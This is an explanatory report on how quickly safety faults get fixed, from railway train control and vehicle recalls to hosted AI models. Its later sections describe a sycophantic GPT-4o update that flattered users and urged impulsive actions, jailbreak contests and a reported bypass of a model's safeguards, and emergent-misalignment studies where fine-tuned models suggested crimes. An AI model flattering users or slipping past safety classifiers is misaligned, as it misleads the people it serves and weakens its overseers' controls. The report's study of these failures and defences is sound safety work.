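The interviews suggest which obstacles mattered most by 2015. Of the 29 railways, 22 named integrating and testing the system as an actual or possible source of delay, and 21 named developing its components. Nineteen mentioned compatibility, eight mentioned approval of the antenna poles, and seven mentioned radio spectrum. Antenna approval might have ranked higher in an earlier survey, because the halt to construction was over by 2015. Software problems lasted into 2020, when late deliveries were still causing trouble for New York's two big commuter railways, according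 to the MTA (2020), which runs them. One of the two, Metro-North, did not activate software on one fleet of trains until 3 December.

### The argument over extensions

Of the 29 railways, 27 wanted Congress to postpone the 2015 deadline. Progressive Railroading reported that Edward Hamberger, president of the Association of American Railroads, said the date "was not realistic" for a system that needed so much testing. According to Metro Magazine, railways also warned that they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes if Congress did not act. Without an extension, they would have faced fines of up to $25,000 per violation per day from January 2016, and greater liability if an unprotected train crashed.

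Many railways wanted the same later date for everyone, because hosts and tenants could hardly work to different dates. One large freight company also feared that if it switched on the new system first and a breakdown slowed its trains, competitors that had not yet switched theirs on could take advantage.

Critics thought the railways had had long enough. Metro Magazine reported that NTSB member Jennifer Homendy called for "no more extensions, no more excuses, and no more delays". In 2015 the regulator pointed out that it had not fundamentally changed the technical requirements since finalising them in January 2010. Its later amendments had only reduced the mileage covered.

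Progress varied widely, even between railways installing the same system. By July 2015, BNSF, the successor to Burlington Northern, had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives, while Union Pacific had completed none of its 6,532. BNSF had an advantage because it had already tested a forerunner of I-ETMS. Union Pacific had, however, fitted radios to 1,855 locomotives and mapped all its track. Metrolink, the railway involved at Chatsworth, had equipped all 109 of its locomotives. Most railways probably could not have met the 2015 deadline, because the server was unfinished, but some could have come much closer.

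The 2015 extension came with stricter supervision. Railways had to install all their hardware by 2018 to qualify for more time, and in 2017 the regulator fined some of them for missing hardware targets. The rapid progress of 2017 and 2018 suggests the stricter supervision helped, although the technology had also matured by then. Installing PTC could also be dangerous. In February 2018 an Amtrak train hit a parked freight train at Cayce, South Carolina, killing two crew members. The signals were off so that workers could install PTC, according to Trains (2021).

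### The years before and after the mandate

The 2008 law came 39 years after the Darien collision, and PTC took another 12 years to reach full operation. About three-quarters of the 51 years had therefore passed before any railway had a general obligation to install PTC.

The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents from 1969 to 2020 that PTC could have prevented. According to Trains, they killed 305 people, about six a year, and injured 6,883. The count includes only accidents the board investigated. Meanwhile, railways were preventing collisions by other means, such as better training and stricter operating rules. Trains reports that main-line collisions fell from 244 in 1975 to 79 in 2005 and 19 in 2015, before PTC was operating on most of the required track.

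Political reluctance explains only part of the 39-year delay. GPS did not exist in 1969, and the systems of the 1980s could not cover lines without signals, which make up about 40% of the North American network. When the technology improved, regulators still found that it cost more than the accidents it would prevent. This gave them a reason to wait beyond pressure from the industry, though one can object to putting a price on lives this way or argue that the estimates left out wider benefits. Given the difficulties after 2008, a law passed in, say, 1990 probably would not have produced a working national system by 2002.

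The older technology strengthens the case for blaming the railways and their regulators. Germany, Britain and France had had some form of automatic train control since the 1930s, and American regulators had required it since 1947 on lines where trains ran at 80 miles per hour or more. In 1984 the Federal Railroad Administration considered changing that threshold but kept it. The track at Chatsworth had no automatic stop device and no signals in the cab, reportedly in part because the freight locomotives that shared the line would have needed the equipment too.

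## How fast fixes to ordinary software are delivered and approved

Positive train control was slow to install partly because locomotives and track lacked the equipment to run its software. Many newer products already have a computer and a network connection, so the maker can send a fix to units in service without anyone visiting them. For vehicles, this is called an over-the-air update.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

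In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because of Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had concluded that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse by drivers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla planned to start sending new software to some of the cars on or shortly after 12 December, and to the rest later. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

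Tesla's own counts, published in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), give the following coverage.

| End of quarter | Cars fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an exposure of about 11 weeks, compared with about 11 years for air brakes on freight cars. The true figure may be much lower, because most of the cars fixed by March could have received the update in the first few weeks.

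The last few cars in the Autopilot recall took far longer. Tesla fixed only about 14,000 in 2025, and nearly 24,000 were still listed as unfixed at the end of the year. Some of those have probably left the road, although Tesla counted none as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is implausible for two million cars built since 2012. A later Tesla recall, for software that might not detect an unlatched hood, had reached 99.3% of 1.85 million cars by June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

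Deciding to send the update took much longer than sending it. NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It stepped up the investigation in June 2022 and began discussing its tentative conclusions with Tesla in October 2023. Tesla never accepted the analysis, but on 5 December, almost 28 months after the investigation opened, it agreed to a recall to settle the matter. Two days later, new cars were leaving the factory with the changed software.

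### Whether the update worked

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. That number alone is weak evidence, because it does not show whether crashes had become rarer per mile. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to work that out.

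The agency also objected that when its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Another objection was that one of the five parts of the remedy was switched off by default on recalled cars, and owners had to find the setting in a menu. This part was meant to help drivers who turned the wheel by accident and cancelled the automatic steering without noticing. With the setting on, the car would also stop controlling its speed when this happened, and would slow down noticeably. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" Tesla had much analysis proving the changes would improve safety.

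NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. Until it does, 98.8% is best read as the share of cars that received the update, and the share of cars the update protects could be much smaller.

Over-the-air fixes can satisfy the regulator. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA had closed an investigation into failing power steering on about 376,000 Teslas after the company fixed the fault remotely. That fault was in the car's electronics, where engineers can measure whether a repair works. Showing that a louder or larger warning keeps drivers' attention on the road is harder.

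### Waymo's school-bus fix

In autumn 2025, self-driving taxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, began driving on after stopping for school buses that still had their stop arms out. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software sometimes classified a car as blocking the bus and needing to move. Waymo owns all the cars in its American fleet that the resulting recall covered, so it did not need customers to accept an update.

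According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's monitoring detected the first known incident, which happened on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send a fix outside its normal release schedule. It updated all 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. If the pace was even, the average vehicle waited about six days after installation began, compared with the 44 days between the first known incident and the start of installation. Waymo decided to conduct a formal recall only on 2 December, after every car had the new software.

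A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this fix had also failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, because the period after it was several times longer than the period before. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

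After a later problem involving construction zones, the company kept its cars off freeways while engineers looked for the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American car companies can install a software fix without the regulator's prior approval, though the regulator can hold them accountable afterwards. Aircraft makers need approval first, which can take a long time, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX.

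The Boeing 737 Max had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. It was the longest grounding of a jetliner in American history, according to Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*.

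The 20 months divide roughly as follows, although the work overlapped:

- **Redesign, about two months.** Boeing had started changing MCAS after the first crash, and in May 2019 it announced that the new software was finished. The new version compared two sensors and limited how far the system could push the nose down.
- **Newly found faults, about 13 months.** In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a failure in a flight-control computer could also push the nose down, and that a pilot might not recover quickly enough. Boeing had to redesign the software again so that the aircraft's two computers checked each other. Reviewers also raised concerns about the wiring.
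- **Certification, almost five months.** The FAA made its certification flights around the end of June 2020. It then published the proposed changes, took comments from the public and issued its final order in November.
- **Pilot training, about two months of that period.** Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union spent nine days evaluating the proposed training. The FAA published a draft report on 6 October and took comments until 2 November, according to the FAA (2020).

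The 737 MAX could not return to service on the day of approval. Airlines first had to have the flight-control software and computers updated on each plane and give their pilots new simulator training (The Washington Times, 2020). The FAA also had to approve each American airline's revised training programme (AINonline, *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max*, 2020), and it kept responsibility for inspecting in person each aircraft built during the grounding (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020).

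An over-the-air connection would have saved very little of this time. It might even have done harm if Boeing had been free to use it in May 2019, when the company considered the software finished, because the aircraft would have returned to service with the computer fault still in them.

The dangerous delay was the four and a half months between the crashes, when the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators are understandably reluctant to ground an aircraft after one accident. The long approval did not expose passengers to the fault because the aircraft were grounded.

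### The CrowdStrike outage

Fast delivery can also cause failures. CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon to companies and public bodies. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and starts early when the computer boots. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack, so that it can recognise them without a new version of the program.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files with an error in it. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, GeekWire reported, but many of them ran airlines and other critical services.

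CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file format that had 21 fields and a program on the customer's computer that supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new file required a check of that field, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

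Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that were already crashing. Some downloaded the corrected file after a restart. Others crashed again before they could download it, and someone had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July.

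More than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include installations that never crashed, so a smaller share of the affected machines had recovered by each date.

Preventing a repeat took longer than withdrawing the faulty file. CrowdStrike added a check to its internal tools on 27 July, planned to release a corrected program to customers by 9 August, and expected to finish improving its checking software by 19 August. It could withdraw the file within 78 minutes on the first day because engineers only had to restore the previous version, which still worked.

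The company already released new versions of the program gradually, first to its own staff and then to customers who had volunteered to receive them early. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent out the attack files without these precautions, so customers who had chosen to stay on an older version received the faulty file too. It crashed every Windows version of the program from 7.11, released in February, onwards.

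### Staged rollout

CrowdStrike responded by adopting staged rollout for the files as well. In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small share of users and watches for trouble. If it finds none, it widens the release. Otherwise, it stops and returns the first group to the earlier version. Engineers often call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.

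Suppose a product has 10 million users, and the company releases updates on this schedule:

| Days after release starts | Share with the update | Users with the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1 to 2 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 to 3 | 50% | 5,000,000 |
| From 3 | 100% | 10,000,000 |

If the update is bad and engineers notice on the first day, it reaches 100,000 people. An immediate release would have reached all 10 million. If the update is a good safety fix, however, most users wait for it, and exposure is

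E = 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.39 days.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the risk of a bad update and on how much harm each mistake does. Let q be the chance that the update is bad, D the harm a bad update does to each user it reaches, and h the daily harm to each user from the failure it is supposed to fix. If engineers always catch a bad update in the first stage, staging saves an average of 0.99qD per user and costs 2.39(1 − q)h. With a 1% chance of a bad update, it pays when

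D > 239h.

For staging to be worthwhile, a bad update has to do more harm than 239 days of the original failure. That is plausible for CrowdStrike's files, since each adds a little protection against new attacks but can disable the computer if it is faulty. It is much less plausible if the known failure is injuring people every day and the remedy is a simple return to an earlier version. If a company shortens each stage to an hour, exposure falls to 2.39 hours and the threshold to about ten days.

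With the same 1% first stage, the CrowdStrike file would have crashed roughly 85,000 machines, assuming the company reacted just as quickly. Crashes are easy to notice. A short first stage is much less useful for a fault that appears slowly or rarely. If a fault affects a fraction p of users during a stage, the chance that it affects at least one of n users is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A group of 100,000 users is almost certain to include some cases of a fault that affects one user in 10,000. If the fault affects one user in a million, the chance that the group includes any case is only about 10%, and someone would still have to recognise it as a fault.

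Waymo's school-bus fault may have gone undetected in this way. The release that caused it was dated 20 August 2025, but the company did not deploy it widely until mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. A few weeks of limited use apparently did not reveal the problem, perhaps because the cars encountered too few school buses.

### Which stages become faster

Network delivery mainly shortens the last of the four stages of a fix. Tesla took weeks and Waymo took days to update vehicles that would otherwise have had to go to a workshop. Network delivery works only while the device can still connect, which is why CrowdStrike's customers had to repair computers by hand. A faulty update to a hosted AI model does not disable its users' computers in this way.

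A data connection to its cars can also help a company notice a failure, as Waymo did through its monitoring, but people may still disagree about what to do. Tesla and NHTSA disputed whether drivers' misuse of Autopilot was a defect in the car, and even more data from the cars might not have resolved that.

Development is faster only when the company can restore a sound earlier version. CrowdStrike could do this, but Boeing had to design a new fix and then redesign it. Testing takes as long as it did before, unless the company does part of it by releasing the fix to a few users at a time. Car companies have more freedom to do this than aircraft makers, but the auto safety regulator has since questioned whether the fixes that Tesla and Waymo installed quickly were good enough.

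## The ways to fix a hosted AI model and the time each takes

The company that hosts an AI model can fix it in six main ways. It can change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. It can restrict access, roll users back to an earlier version, or use a safety classifier to screen inputs and outputs. If these are not enough, it can post-train the model again or replace it. The first four need no new weights, so they are usually much faster.

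| Fix | What changes | Time in recent cases | Does it reach customers pinned to an old snapshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions before the user's text | Hours | Not if they write their own prompt |
| Restriction | Who can use a model or feature | Hours | Yes |
| Rollback | Which existing version answers | About a day | No, they have to switch themselves |
| Safety classifier | The screening around the model | Up to 18 days, including government review | Yes, if the provider screens that model |
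| New post-training | The weights | Four to ten weeks between updates | No |
| New model | The weights | About ten weeks between releases | No |

The last two rows give the time between releases. Each release may take longer than that to prepare, because a company can work on several at once.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used two of these fixes in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday 28 April it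 began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

The update was therefore in full use for about three days before the rollback began. The rollback then took about 12 hours on average to reach a user, assuming traffic moved back at an even pace. As with the A320, noticing the fault and deciding what to do took most of the time.

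Fast delivery had also spread the fault, because the update reached all its users in about a day, about as long as the rollback later took to remove it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used this model in those few days. Customers who had pinned a dated GPT-4o snapshot should have been unaffected. OpenAI's changelog for developers lists no GPT-4o update that April.

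Editing the system prompt was the quicker repair because OpenAI could change the text without changing the model. OpenAI said the edit reduced much of the harm but published no measurement. An instruction to be less flattering doesn't remove the tendency that training put into the weights, so the model can still flatter users when it follows the instruction unevenly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Willison (2025) called the edit a temporary fix. Changing ChatGPT's prompt also doesn't help businesses that use the model through the API with their own prompts.

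### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

In OpenAI's post-training, the model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

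An invented example shows how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w, which means w > 1/3.

Below that weight, training still favours honesty. Several small changes that each favour agreeable answers could together cross the threshold, although none would alone.

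Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding and personality among other things, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this trial relied on measures that flattery tends to improve, such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. A longer or larger trial with the same measures might have made OpenAI more confident in the faulty update.

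Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### When rollback works

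OpenAI could repair ChatGPT within a day by restoring the previous version, which had been in public use without this fault. Engineers did not need to train a new model and had little to test. CrowdStrike had the same advantage when it withdrew its faulty file.

A rollback also discards the update's improvements, including the fresher data that OpenAI had added in April. It cannot fix a fault that every earlier version shares, such as a previously unnoticed weakness to some kind of misuse. It also affects only users whose version the provider chooses. If a customer has pinned a faulty snapshot, the provider can recommend an older one, but the customer has to change the snapshot name in its own software.

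### Restricting access

Withdrawing a model can be as quick as changing a prompt, and it reaches every user. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day. Pinning a version of either model did not preserve access, because every version was disabled. Anthropic's other models kept working.

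The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Customers with harmless uses lost the model for more than two weeks, until access returned on 1 July.

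Providers can also restrict individual people. OpenAI's customers can attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, and in June 2026 OpenAI released a dashboard showing which requests it had blocked based on these identifiers. Such a block doesn't affect the customer's other users, but it stops only the person the provider has noticed, so someone else can still trigger the same failure.

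### What safety classifiers achieve and cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a safety classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, which software translates and rephrases to add variety. Engineers then train a classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, they can revise the list and repeat the process without retraining the model that the classifier guards.

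The researchers were mainly concerned with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the harmful questions in a field. The researchers invited 405 people to look for one in a prototype that protected against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and offered up to $15,000 for a success. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours. None of them found a single method that got useful answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it unusable as a product.

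An improved version of the classifiers, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was far more practical. With these classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing cost rose by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

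Anthropic then opened a public demonstration in which participants tried to jailbreak the system into answering eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout. It argued that in a real product, staff would watch for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and would update the classifiers when a weakness appeared.

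The 2025 design judged questions and answers separately, and later testing found attacks that exploited this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This was more robust but took 50% more computing power. They offset the increase by screening in two steps. In the final system, a probe checks all traffic, using very little computing power because it reuses calculations the guarded model makes while writing its answer. Only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a larger classifier.

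The researchers compared four systems. A "serious weakness" here means an attack that got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
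| The same, in two steps | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs roughly 1% extra computing, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which used a different model and a different set of rules. In the table, the earlier design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

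The gain in robustness is plausible but less certain than it looks from the figures. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they were not, and the bounties and test questions also changed between systems.

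### How quickly a provider can update a classifier

Anthropic retrained a classifier while Fable 5 was offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new version blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The work took at most 18 days, from the order on 12 June to the end of the export controls on 30 June. Review with the government took up an unknown part of that time, so the training may have been much faster. A provider can also make an existing classifier stricter without retraining it, by lowering the score at which it blocks.

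Both methods tend to flag more harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the June classifier flagged routine coding and debugging more often than its predecessor. Two months earlier, after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, users had complained of a surge in wrongly blocked requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

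Reducing these errors took longer than adding the protection. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system can pass it to the less capable Opus 4.8. On 7 August, two months after the launch, an update cut these switches by about 85% for biology questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). For cybersecurity, the next version's safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that improvement came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

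Customers get a new classifier without migrating to another model, but they may have to adapt their products to it, because some requests that worked the day before can start failing. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to detect a blocked request and send it to Opus 4.8.

### Whether new classifiers reach older models

A provider can put a new classifier in front of an old snapshot. Anthropic tested its 2026 system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, about two months after that model's snapshot date. Google uses a classifier for images of child sexual abuse to screen requests to all the Claude models it hosts, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

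Providers may not extend every new classifier to all their older models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocking of dangerous cybersecurity requests on those two families without giving version numbers, but ITPro reported the blocking as new with Opus 4.7. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted, and until October 2026 this exemption scheme covered only Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). If Anthropic had also been blocking such requests on earlier models, it would presumably have offered exemptions for those too. The protection therefore probably started with Opus 4.7 and did not reach customers on older models.

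One reason for leaving older models out is that they are usually less capable, so misusing them may do less harm. Every classifier also costs money to run and annoys some users. The probe in the 2026 system made screening cheap, but it depends on the internal workings of one particular model, so engineers have to train a new probe for each model they want to protect, including old snapshots. A classifier that reads only text is easier to move between models.

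In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic took this as evidence that the technique was not very dangerous. If it had been dangerous, a classifier on Fable 5 alone would have left the same help available from other models.

### Hiding a fault or buying time

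One objection to prompts and classifiers is that they cover a fault without removing it. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the attacks from their bounty programme against different set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with the usual training. Adding a classifier for inputs reduced this to 2%, and adding another for outputs reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers did not improve the model itself, so anyone who found a way round them would meet the same weak defences as before.

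Anthropic says no single defence is reliable, so it uses several. It wants jailbreaks to be either narrow or very hard to find, and it monitors use so that it can shut down those that succeed. For this monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Combining defences helps most when they make different mistakes. If two defences each miss 5% of attacks independently, both miss only 0.25%, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's results differed more from a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' results differed from each other, which helps to explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

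Even an imperfect layer can greatly reduce exposure while engineers work on the model. Suppose retraining takes 60 days, and a classifier that stops 95% of the harm is ready after 14. Exposure is then

E = 14 + 0.05 × 46 = 16.3 days,

compared with 60 days without the classifier. This assumes that the 95% holds up. It may do so for a failure that users meet by accident, but people who want to misuse a model keep trying and share what works, as the last two days of the public demonstration suggest. The provider then has to keep updating the classifier just to maintain its coverage.

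The time gained by adding a classifier also helps only if the company uses it to work on a lasting repair. Once a classifier has stopped the complaints, the company is under less pressure to pay for retraining. A lasting repair may not be possible for some dangers, such as cyberattacks, because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps a defender secure it. ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training and still released it with classifiers. The objection to relying on classifiers is more convincing for a fault like sycophancy. A classifier might detect a flattering answer and block it, but it cannot supply a better one, so a lasting repair has to change how the model answers.

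### New post-training and new models

New post-training changes the weights and can remove an unwanted behaviour from the model itself. After the rollback, OpenAI was still working on such a fix, revising how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted for more. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training. More recently, it has made updates about once a month. OpenAI released the API name chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on 5 May 2026 and updated it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August.

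Post-training can have side effects that engineers miss. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, came from a post-training update. Engineers therefore have to test much more than the behaviour they meant to change, and the training and testing together make post-training a more expensive fix than a classifier.

The company can change more in a new model, including the data used in the initial training run. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five more flagship models by July 2026, an average of one every 67 days. A fault found at a random time in that period would have been an average of about 38 days from the next release. But few fixes could have made it into that release, because the model would have been largely finished when the fault was found. Some of these models may also have shared the same initial training, in which case completely new models came less often than every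 67 days.

Customers who stay on a specific dated version of a model get neither kind of fix. In January 2026, OpenAI switched several of its audio model names to newer versions, and it also listed the dated names of the previous versions for anyone who still needed them.

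## What retraining costs in money, time and side effects

A fault in a model's weights stays there until the developer trains the model again. The smallest correction is a fine-tune, in which engineers continue training the finished model on a hundred to a few thousand examples. A full post-training run repeats the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. A new pretraining run starts from untrained weights and repeats the training on the original mass of text. Training can take from half an hour to a couple of months, but finding the fault and checking what else has changed can take longer.

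### Prices and durations

The cheapest documented corrections come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme. AI agents corrected faults in small open models, using training runs of about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours and tried roughly 150 methods. At $4 an hour each, the agents cost at most $960 per fault. The training runs took about 75 hours of chip time, which would cost about $300 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. Each correction therefore cost under $1,500, not counting the tests.

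OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish comparable figures for full post-training or initial runs of their flagship models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published them for an older model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The initial run took under two months and 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. These figures exclude staff, data and earlier experiments. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so full post-training of a flagship model probably costs far more today.

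Anthropic describes a correction that used just over 2,000 examples as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If that ratio counts examples, the production procedure uses roughly 30 million.

Some improvements have to start even earlier. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, ranged from choosing the initial training data to grading answers in reinforcement learning.

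### How a small fine-tune can break or repair a model

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini.

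To find out why, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder to break it down into 2.1 million separate features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and strengthened each in turn to see which produced the misbehaviour. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the badly trained versions.

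The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many characters from its initial training text. When engineers train it on bad answers in one subject, the model can easily fit them by strengthening a bad character, which behaves badly in other subjects too. Later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a way to extract the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any bad training, so this activity is more likely to be a cause of the bad behaviour than a by-product of the training.

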